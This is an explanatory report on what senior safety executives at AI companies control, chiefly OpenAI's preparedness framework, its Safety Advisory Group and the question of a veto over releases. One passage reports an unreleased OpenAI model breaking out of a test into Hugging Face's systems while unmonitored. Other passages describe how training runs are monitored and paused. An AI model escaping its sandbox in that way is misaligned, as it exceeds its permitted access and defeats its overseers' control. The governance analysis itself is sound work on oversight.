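# Senior safety executives at AI companies: what they control, and whether they change outcomes

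## What AI companies assess, and who is put in charge of it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability then available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Since 2023 such companies have been publishing policies on how they test their models for the ability to cause a catastrophe, or to help a person cause one, and some of them have put a named senior person in charge of that work. OpenAI created a head of preparedness, who works under a head of safety systems, while Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. In this report, "safety executive" means anyone in such a post. It is harder than their titles suggest to find out what these executives control and whether having one changes how a company behaves.

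### What counts as a catastrophe

Each company sets its own threshold for the harms it assesses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "severe harm" for anything that would kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or do economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. To judge whether a model could contribute to harm on that scale, OpenAI most closely tracks the model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

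OpenAI also uses a second, much lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion of damage would be far above that threshold but far below the one in the Preparedness Framework. A safety executive's remit therefore depends a good deal on which document defines it.

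### From training to release

The developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text and other data, then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. Staff save copies during training and test them. Once a version is useful enough, the company's own employees use it to write code and run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and it often begins well before anyone outside the company has access. Finally, the company releases the model, sometimes to a few chosen customers before everyone else.

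OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out precautions for each of the same three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. At release, the main concern becomes misuse and misbehaviour across a very large number of users.

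An AI model can cause harm before its developer decides to release it. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model that the company had not yet decided to release broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

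The British government's view has moved the same way. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety executive whose authority begins only when the company decides whether to release a model has no say over a growing part of the risk.

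### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests models for catastrophic risk and what it does with the results. Under OpenAI's framework, staff first run automated tests on the model. If they need more evidence, they add slower work, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies by outside groups. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the company sets in advance. In cybersecurity, a model crosses the lower threshold, High, if for example it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It crosses the upper threshold, Critical, if for example it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. When a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse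 certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or securing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse of a High model before release. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Reviewers then judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Finally, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision.

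OpenAI first rated a model at the upper threshold on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

Nearly all of the procedure requires judgment. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways of drawing an ability out. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Assessing safeguards also requires judgment. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers five practices: filtering training data, training the model further afterwards, monitoring its use, controlling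 who has access, and evaluating it before deployment. Two competent people could look at the same filters and the same red-team results (records of deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards) and disagree about whether the remaining risk is small enough. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so someone must decide what is sufficient.

Rivals' conduct also affects the judgment. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. Its own conditions require it to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

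Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Since the third version, of February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Answering that question takes more judgment than deciding whether a model has passed a test.

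### The posts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists internal and external oversight among their shared features. Companies that share this feature may still divide the oversight among their own people differently.

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023. In a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, the company said the team added to the existing work of its Safety Systems group. The head of preparedness leads the technical side of the preparedness framework by tracking new abilities, modelling how they could lead to severe harm and designing ways to prevent it. The post sits inside Safety Systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Calls for a Head of Preparedness at OpenAI*. The head of safety systems runs that wider organisation.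 Johannes Heidecke, who took over the job in 2024, handled model alignment, the design of training rewards and preparedness evaluations, The Next Web reported when he left in July 2026.

Neither post has been stable. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI moved an earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024 and was advertising the job at the end of 2025. It then hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. After Heidecke left, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. In its reply, quoted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all report to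 Jain, and did not mention a head of preparedness. OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that different people are now responsible for different risks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the company's framework, and the officer's duties include approving some decisions about development and deployment. The older model for all of these jobs is a bank's chief risk officer, who measures how much the bank could lose from lending and trading and enforces limits on those losses, normally from outside the departments that make money by taking the risks.

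A chief information security officer protects the company's systems and secrets, including model weights, from intruders and dishonest insiders. This work supplies one of the safeguards in a framework, but a company with valuable but harmless models would need the same officer. OpenAI lists its chief information security officer separately from the heads of safety systems and preparedness among the people who may propose changes to its governance framework. An alignment research lead directs research into getting models to do what their developers intend. That research may produce a new test or safeguard, and the lead may have strong views about a launch, but judging whether a particular model is safe enough to release is a separate job, even where one person does both.

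### Six kinds of control

Outsiders can learn almost nothing from an executive's title about what that executive can do when colleagues disagree. It helps to distinguish six kinds of control, because a company can grant any of them without the others.

- Obtaining information: the executive can see test results, training plans and incident reports without needing permission from the teams under review. This is worth only as much as the measurements behind it. With no monitoring on the model that got into Hugging Face, no monitoring record existed for anyone to demand.
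- Assessing: the executive's finding counts as the company's finding. If the executive concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, the company acts on that, and nobody goes looking for a more convenient second opinion.
- Recommending: whoever makes the decision has to receive the executive's advice, with reasons, before making it.
- Blocking: the company cannot go ahead without the executive's consent. This is a veto. A right to hold up a launch until a review is complete is weaker, since it runs out when the review ends.
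- Commanding resources: the executive can put staff, money and computing power into safety work without bargaining for them. The amounts can be large. OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing they need, Constantin reported.
- Going over the chief executive's head: the executive can take a disagreement to the board directly, without asking the chief executive and without risking the job. A board's right to call for reports is no substitute, because directors have to know that there is something to ask about.

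An adviser without a veto can still have a great deal of influence. A chief executive who trusts the adviser may follow every recommendation for years, and outsiders will see the same record as if the adviser could block a launch. The two arrangements lead to different decisions only when the adviser and the chief executive want different things, so a list of cautious decisions is weak evidence of who had the power to make them.

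In a hypothetical example, a company plans to release a model, and its safety executive, Lind, has access to every test result. The model broke into a realistic copy of a corporate network with no human help in 6 of 20 trials, and the company's threshold is 4. Lind rules that the model has crossed the threshold, and the company accepts the ruling. The product team adds a filter to catch requests for attacks, but Lind's testers get past it in an afternoon. Lind then recommends a six-week delay to the chief executive and asks for eight engineers to rebuild the filter.

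The chief executive reads the memo carefully, asks sensible questions and decides against the delay because a rival's model is due the following week. Lind has had all the available information, made the official assessment and delivered the recommendation in time, but has no power to stop the release. The engineers work for the head of product, who needs them for the launch. The board meets in a month, and the chief executive sets its agenda. The company releases the model on Tuesday with the filter unchanged, without anyone breaking its policy.

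## What a head of preparedness is asked to produce

In the example above, Lind was responsible for the assessment and the chief executive for the decision. OpenAI divides responsibility the same way. Its head of preparedness answers for whether the tests were good enough, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether gaps are reported honestly. The chief executive or a delegate answers for what the company then does.

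### The job OpenAI advertised

In December 2025 OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus equity for a new head of preparedness within Safety Systems. The listing, *Head of Preparedness*, makes the holder the "directly responsible leader" for capability evaluations, mitigations (safeguards), and threat models, which describe who might cause severe harm, by what steps, and with what help from the AI model. The job also includes guiding the interpretation of test results, ensuring that they "directly inform launch decisions", and revising the Preparedness Framework as new risks appear.

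The listing does not give the holder the power to decide on launches. The holder must ensure that results inform other people's launch decisions, but OpenAI does not say what the holder can do if those people read the results and launch anyway.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the role would be "a stressful job" and that the new hire would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately", Rogelberg reported. Altman also described assessment work. He wrote that OpenAI already had a strong foundation for measuring what models can do, but now needed a "more nuanced understanding and measurement" of how people could abuse those abilities, and of how to limit the harm without losing the benefits.

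### What OpenAI asked for in 2023

The first version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, named a Preparedness team to do this work. The team was to test models before, during and after training, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It kept a Scorecard that rated risk as low, medium, high or critical, with and without mitigations, in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team also had to look for risks that nobody had listed yet, forecast how risks would change, and send a monthly report to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's internal committee for reviewing such evidence.

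OpenAI included a hypothetical case to show how forecasting would work. The team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models and forecasts, based on this discovery, that cybersecurity risk will reach the critical level within six months, when a new model finishes training. The team has no authority to halt development itself, so it asks the SAG for an urgent review. The SAG and the chief executive accept the forecast, and the company stops developing the model until it has mitigations in place.

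The second version of the framework, from April 2025, doesn't mention a Preparedness team or a head of one. OpenAI gives most of the duties to an unspecified "we" and asks the SAG to oversee the framework with "the safety organization leader". Instead of the monthly report, staff send the SAG a Capabilities Report, which is OpenAI's new name for the Scorecard, and a Safeguards Report where a model needs one.

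The job listing assigns one person duties that the framework leaves to the company as a whole. The post is less secure than it looks because OpenAI can redistribute those duties without changing its published policy. By August 2026, it had different people in charge of different risks.

### From a threat model to a report

The April 2025 framework is still the fullest public account of the work. The work starts with a threat model. OpenAI tracks a kind of ability closely only if it meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and staff must be able to measure it. The harm must reach the framework's severity threshold, must be new in the sense that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

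Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement currently qualify. Persuasion was on the 2023 list, but OpenAI concluded that it did not meet the conditions and now handles it through other policies. In self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. In biology and chemistry, it reaches High when it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

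Staff then run the automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, on every model the framework covers. The tests measure proxies, such as how well a model corrects a faulty laboratory procedure, because nobody can ethically test whether it helps a novice make a weapon. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that signals the model may have crossed the real capability threshold. The framework does not give these scores. If a model stays below them, the SAG may conclude that it is not High and recommend nothing further, so setting an indicative threshold too high could end an inquiry that should have continued.

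The Capabilities Report contains the automated test results and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation". After reading it, the SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive. This is slower expert and laboratory work meant to check what the automated tests seem to show.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the next document is the Safeguards Report. OpenAI says it should contain:

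- the ways in which severe harm could come about in this particular deployment, each matched to safeguards and security controls
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations in the information.

The framework treats harm from malicious users separately from harm by a model acting on its own. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The SAG reviews the argument and makes a recommendation.

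### A model near the High biological threshold

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. The company had judged an earlier model, o3, to be below the High threshold in biology. It was much harder to tell whether the agent had crossed it. OpenAI published the evidence in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). For most of the biological tests, it used a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide the model's knowledge.

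| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | No better than earlier models | All models beat the average human score of 40% |
| Correcting faulty lab protocols (108 questions) | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus answers (54%) |
| Hands-on and obscure knowledge | Above a strong PhD-level expert (63%) | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
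| Hard literature-search questions (10 questions) | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the last test. Its staff found the agent roughly as good as o3 on tasks that needed little searching and better on tasks that needed a lot. During testing, the product apparently changed, and the agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through a long chain of searches and code. On two sets of questions, it scored below o3. OpenAI published the change as an explanation for the lower scores, but the card reports no second attempt.

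OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that an undergraduate would still need laboratory skills and judgment. The model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

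OpenAI treated the agent as High even though it concluded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could push a model past it even if no single one looked important. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the same account publicly. OpenAI later treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High for the same precautionary reasons.

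The public summary of the Safeguards Report follows from that finding. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. One automated monitor picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second, which judged whether a response was dangerous. Staff could ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. On difficult prompts written by specialists, the trained model gave a safe response 88% of the time without the monitors. The first monitor caught 96% of biological content, and the second caught 84% of dangerous content in a test set that OpenAI had filled with hard cases, including attacks that had beaten an earlier version. The SAG found that these layers together sufficiently minimised the risk.

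The framework also requires strong security for the weights of a High model. An outside critique, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI did not say whether it had met its own security standard, and that the standard was too vague for an outsider to check. Readers of the public summary also have difficulty checking the rest of the report, because OpenAI withholds details that might help an attacker.

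### Where judgment enters

The first choice is which threat to model. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, but the experts it consulted also worried that trained biologists would use the agent to create known biological threats. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated that kind of help only medium, which allowed release. In 2025, OpenAI added safeguards against this use before launching the agent. If nobody had raised the scenario, the Safeguards Report could have addressed every threat that had been modeled and still missed this one.

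The comparison with 2021 is another choice of this kind. If staff compared each new model with the chatbots already on the market, each would add only a little, and a company could go from harmless models to very dangerous ones without ever recording a meaningful increase. A fixed baseline prevents this, and I think it is one of the better decisions in the framework.

Assessors also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers took gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and trained it to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology. The original model mostly refused to answer one set of questions, but after the extra training it beat the human experts on them. Its original score had therefore reflected its refusals much more than its knowledge. It remained worse than the experts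 at correcting laboratory protocols, though, even after the researchers built training data aimed at that weakness. Because they had tried hard to fix it, this result is much better evidence of a real limit than a low score on an ordinary test would be.

The indicative threshold also depends on which human baseline is used. On OpenAI's protocol test, the median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus answers scored 54%, so choosing between them moves the threshold by 12 percentage points. Another risk assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), recommends a threshold of 41.3% for troubleshooting biological protocols, based on an average of expert baselines on two related tests. Small decisions about the data can matter as much. OpenAI originally published a score of 43% for o3 on its protocol test, just above the median expert. It then removed more of the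 cases in which the model might have found the answers online, and o3's score fell below the median.

No outside standard settles where the line belongs. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. They propose to work from expected harm instead, for each route by which an attack could happen:

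expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

AI's contribution is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. In an invented example, if AI raised attempts from 10 to 15 a year and the chance of success from 1% to 2%, expected successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. Anterola and colleagues could make rough estimates for cyberattacks, but they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. A head of preparedness has to choose a biological threshold despite the same lack of evidence.

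Finally, someone must decide what an inconclusive result means. When OpenAI was unsure whether ChatGPT agent's biological capabilities were High, it assumed they were. Under the framework, the SAG could instead have found that the agent was below High, as the company had found with o3, which did about as well on many of the same tasks. OpenAI took longer to decide about Astra's cyber capabilities in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence that Astra might be Critical as preliminary and announced stronger safeguards for the company's research. OpenAI ran further evaluations before designating Astra Critical two weeks later.

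### How far the evidence shapes the decision

An honest Capabilities Report on ChatGPT agent could have had the opposite emphasis. It could have said that the agent was no better than earlier models at virology, that it remained below the median expert on laboratory protocols, that its errors could set a user back months, and that nobody had shown it could enable a novice to make a weapon. OpenAI's own card includes all of this. A chief executive who read only this alternative report would probably have seen no reason to treat the launch differently from the previous one. OpenAI's actual report emphasized the accumulation of small gains, and the company launched the agent with safeguards it would not otherwise have had to provide.

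The person who frames the evidence therefore has a good deal of power over a decision that someone else makes. A chief executive can reject a recommendation, but is much less likely to ask about a threat that nobody modelled or a test that nobody ran. Framing matters most when the results are ambiguous, and less when the model clearly passes or fails.

This power has limits, some of them deliberate. The SAG approves the threat models, can demand a deep dive, and can ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence. Outside testers such as SecureBio form their own views. An executive can also use the power to play down risks as well as to expose them. One who wants to please colleagues can choose a more favorable baseline and stop testing a little early, and the report may still contain no false statements.

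### Deadlines and borrowed staff

The obvious objection is that someone else controls the schedule and the staff. OpenAI wanted a head of preparedness who could ship "high-quality work on tight timelines" and lead "a small, high-impact team". That team cannot build most safeguards itself. A more recent OpenAI listing, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, describes the work as setting targets for mitigation and "partnering with other staff to achieve these targets". Those staff have other managers and other work. If the launch date is also fixed, the head of preparedness can choose what to test but won't have time to test everything.

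The testing of ChatGPT agent supports this objection. According to OpenAI's threat model, an attacker would need to use the agent persistently for weeks or months to cause harm. The seven invited experts had three to five hours each, and two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from it. Testers could learn a good deal about what the agent knew in that time, but not what a determined novice would manage after two months with it, which is closer to what the threshold covers.

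A shortage of evidence can, however, count in favour of caution. If the rule is to treat a model as High when in doubt, a rushed assessment leads to more safeguards, which gives the product team a reason to allow more time next year. OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, so engineers need not wait for a formal finding.

I think this reply is right, but it depends on the safeguards being nearly ready. OpenAI had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year before it launched ChatGPT agent, so it could call the model High and release it at the same time. Without that work, the same finding would have delayed the launch, and the head of preparedness would have needed engineers from the teams waiting to launch. Astra is some evidence that OpenAI will accept a more disruptive finding, though it made that one only weeks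 after a model had broken into Hugging Face, when an optimistic reading would have been difficult to defend. A guaranteed testing period, which the April 2025 framework does not set, would make the assessment less dependent on such circumstances.

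## Advice, approval and veto over a release

Once staff have finished the assessment, a company can give its safety executive any of four powers over the release itself.

- Advice: the decision-maker hears the executive's view and is free to act against it.
- Required approval: the company cannot release the model until the executive says yes.
- Veto: the executive can stop the release by saying no. Required approval includes a veto, because the executive can withhold the approval. A company can also grant a bare veto, under which the release goes ahead unless the executive objects.
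- Appeal to a higher body: an executive who loses the argument can take it to someone above the decision-maker, usually the board, who decides the question again.

Required approval and a bare veto have the same effect unless the reviewer runs out of time. In the example, Lind, the safety executive, wanted a six-week delay, and the chief executive wanted to release on Tuesday. Whether the release goes ahead on Tuesday depends on which power Lind holds and whether Lind has reached a view.

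| Lind's power | Lind objects | Lind is still testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | The chief executive decides | The chief executive decides |
| Required approval | No release | No release |
| Bare veto | No release | Release |
| Appeal to the board | Release, unless the board acts by Tuesday | Release |

Lind's board meets in a month, so a right of appeal would be nearly useless unless the company also had to hold the release until the board answered.

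### Who decides at OpenAI

Appendix B of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) an advisory role in releases. For each release the framework covers, the SAG reads the reports, assesses the model's capabilities and the residual risk, and sends its recommendation and reasons to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk.

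OpenAI states explicitly that its leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". If the SAG asks for another round of tests or fails to reach a view, leadership can still release the model. An unfinished review would be enough to block the release if the SAG's approval were required.

Leadership also appoints the members of the SAG, which advises it, to one-year terms that it may renew. It appoints the chair too, and OpenAI expects that post to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI sets no voting rule, so a chair could send leadership a recommendation that most members oppose.

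The head of preparedness runs the tests but has no vote by title, because Appendix B does not reserve a seat for that role. The chief executive could appoint the head of preparedness as a member or chair of the SAG, or delegate the go/no-go decision to them. Any of these changes would matter a great deal, but the chief executive could reverse it just as easily.

After reading a Safeguards Report, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI asks it to keep its further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. The listed options do not include advising the company to shelve a model altogether, though the SAG could presumably keep finding the safeguards insufficient if it thought none would be adequate.

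OpenAI's policy is less clear about what happens if the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive disagrees. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and it makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether they do. On a strict reading, a chief executive who released the model against the SAG's finding would break the company's policy, which would give the SAG something close to a veto. But OpenAI also lets leadership reject the SAG's recommendations and make "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Those words better fit a looser reading, on which the chief executive may reach a different conclusion about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

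The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can also delay a major release "until safety concerns are resolved". State regulators have since attached conditions to the board's role. Within OpenAI's structure, only the board and this committee have powers over a release that bind the chief executive.

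But they don't amount to a right of appeal. Under Appendix B, neither the SAG nor the head of preparedness can require the committee to hear a case, and a release does not have to wait while it considers one. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, or a concern about how the company is applying it. On the looser reading, though, a chief executive who overrules the SAG has not breached the framework.

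Overruling the SAG would at least be hard to hide from the staff. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major release decisions, but makes no such promise about the SAG's advice. It did publish the SAG's finding on ChatGPT agent. But when it announced on 1 September 2026 that it believed Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, it wrote only "we believe" and did not name the person who decided or report what the SAG had recommended. The SAG may have agreed, but readers can't tell from the announcement.

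### The 2023 version and the coming rewrite

OpenAI divided power in much the same way in December 2023. Under the beta framework, the SAG advised, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. In 2025, OpenAI changed the standard that the decision-maker applies and what the board receives without asking.

Under the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company could release a model only if its risk score after mitigation was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. The 2025 version replaces this score with a judgment about whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI had a good reason for the change. Staff had produced the old score partly by rerunning capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, which OpenAI now calls flawed. A model that refuses every test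 question gets a low score even if an attacker could quickly get past the refusals. Still, a chief executive who wants to launch a model can more easily argue that its safeguards are sufficient than dispute a score of "high".

The board's formal position also became weaker. Its Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" instead of the monthly report, and must ask for anything more.

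The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still governed releases in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported a rewrite in August. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the governance framework it published the same day refers readers to Appendix B for the rules on deployment. OpenAI judged Astra against a definition of Critical that matched the April 2025 wording almost exactly, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September.

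In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not yet set a standard for safeguards at that level, and the framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had. The company ended up working out the safeguards for Astra while preparing to release it. Nobody could check them against a standard written in advance, so the decision depended even more than usual on who had the power to call them adequate. When OpenAI promised to revise the framework, it wrote about coordinating monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, but did not mention changing who decides.

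### The argument for a veto

The argument for giving the safety executive a veto is that an unsafe release can do far more harm than a needless delay, and the company may be unable to undo the damage. For the models at issue this is almost true by definition, since OpenAI tracks only abilities whose harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The method of release also matters, because the company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

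The chief executive must also be inclined, at least sometimes, to release an unsafe model. They could do so in good faith, because a rival's launch date is known, while the probability of a catastrophe is small and disputed even among the safety staff. OpenAI provided some evidence against this premise in August 2026, when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release and held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. But it did so just after the Hugging Face breach, when Axios described the leading companies as under growing scrutiny. A chief executive's behaviour in a quieter month, with a competitor about to launch, would be better evidence.

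A veto is useful only if the safety executive notices some dangers that the chief executive misses. This is plausible, since the safety executive works on the tests all week while the chief executive reads a summary. But the advantage is easy to overstate, because both usually rely on the same Capabilities Report, so a flaw in the testing will mislead them both.

Advice is also most likely to fail when it matters most, because it is much harder for a company to give up a launch than to delay it by a week or add a filter. A chief executive can therefore follow almost every recommendation and still reject the most important one. OpenAI does not publish how often leadership overrules the SAG, and a published rate would be of little use unless it separated advice to make small changes from advice to stop a launch.

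The last premise is that nobody else can stop the release in time. This is the weakest premise, because a company could make it false by letting the head of preparedness take a disagreement to the board's committee and delaying the release until the committee answered. That would serve most of a veto's purpose without giving one executive the final say over another. Under Appendix B, the committee can reverse the decision, but nothing guarantees that it will hear about the disagreement before the model is public.

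Even if every premise holds, the argument supports a veto only over a narrow class of releases, such as models at or near a capability threshold. It does not justify vetoing a new voice feature, and it is compatible with letting the board override a veto in writing.

### Three objections

The most common worry is excess caution. People will blame the safety executive for a model that does harm, but hardly anyone will notice a good model that was never released, so the executive has a reason to block too many releases. Doing so can also reduce safety. While testing Astra's ability to write attacks, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. If defenders get such a model later, they also fix their flaws later. A company can reduce the problem by requiring written reasons for a veto and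 letting it lapse after a few weeks unless the executive renews it. It cannot remove the problem, because a reviewer who catches more unsafe models will also stop some safe ones.

A second signature might also weaken accountability. Under Appendix B, one identifiable person accepts the residual risk. If two people must approve, each may check less carefully because the other is also checking, and after an accident the chief executive can point out that the head of preparedness signed too. A safety executive who signs also has a stake in the release, which makes it more awkward to report later that the release was a mistake.

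The usual way to make responsibility clear is to have the safety executive and the chief executive sign different statements. The safety executive certifies that the safeguards meet the company's standard, and the chief executive decides whether to release a model that meets it. This works well if the standard is precise. When the standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the two statements are hard to separate, so a company that wants clear responsibility has to write a more precise standard first.

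A more serious objection is that a veto is too risky for the executive to use. An executive who blocks a flagship launch defies the chief executive in front of hundreds of colleagues who worked on it, and may lose the job soon afterwards. One who expects to survive only one veto will save it for something worse, and may approve several doubtful models in the meantime. The company can still tell the public that its safety executive has a veto, which will reassure people a little more than it should.

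Supporters of a veto can answer that it works without being used, but this is true only if people believe the executive would use it. A product team that knows the executive could block the launch will then build safeguards and bring in testers earlier. If everyone expects the executive to be too frightened to use the veto, it gives the team no such incentive.

A better answer is to make stopping routine. Required approval does this better than a bare veto, because it takes much less courage to say that the tests need another four days than to forbid a launch. OpenAI already has a rule of this type for its research. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer can therefore pause a run without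 defying anyone. Appendix B sets the opposite default for releases, since leadership can proceed while the SAG is still unsure.

### What a second reviewer adds

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes get them wrong. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project, even if others have rejected it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones. Which does better depends on how common bad projects are and how harmful it is to accept a bad project or reject a good one.

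When a safety executive has a veto, a model is released only if both the chief executive and the safety executive approve it. In an example with invented numbers, each of them approves an unsafe model with probability 0.30 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.10, and their mistakes are independent. An unsafe model here is one that a fully informed reviewer would hold back.

| Who can release the model | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
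| --- | --- | --- |
| Either reviewer alone (polyarchy) | 51% | 1% |
| One decider | 30% | 10% |
| One decider, who overrides half of the adviser's objections | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Both must approve (hierarchy) | 9% | 19% |

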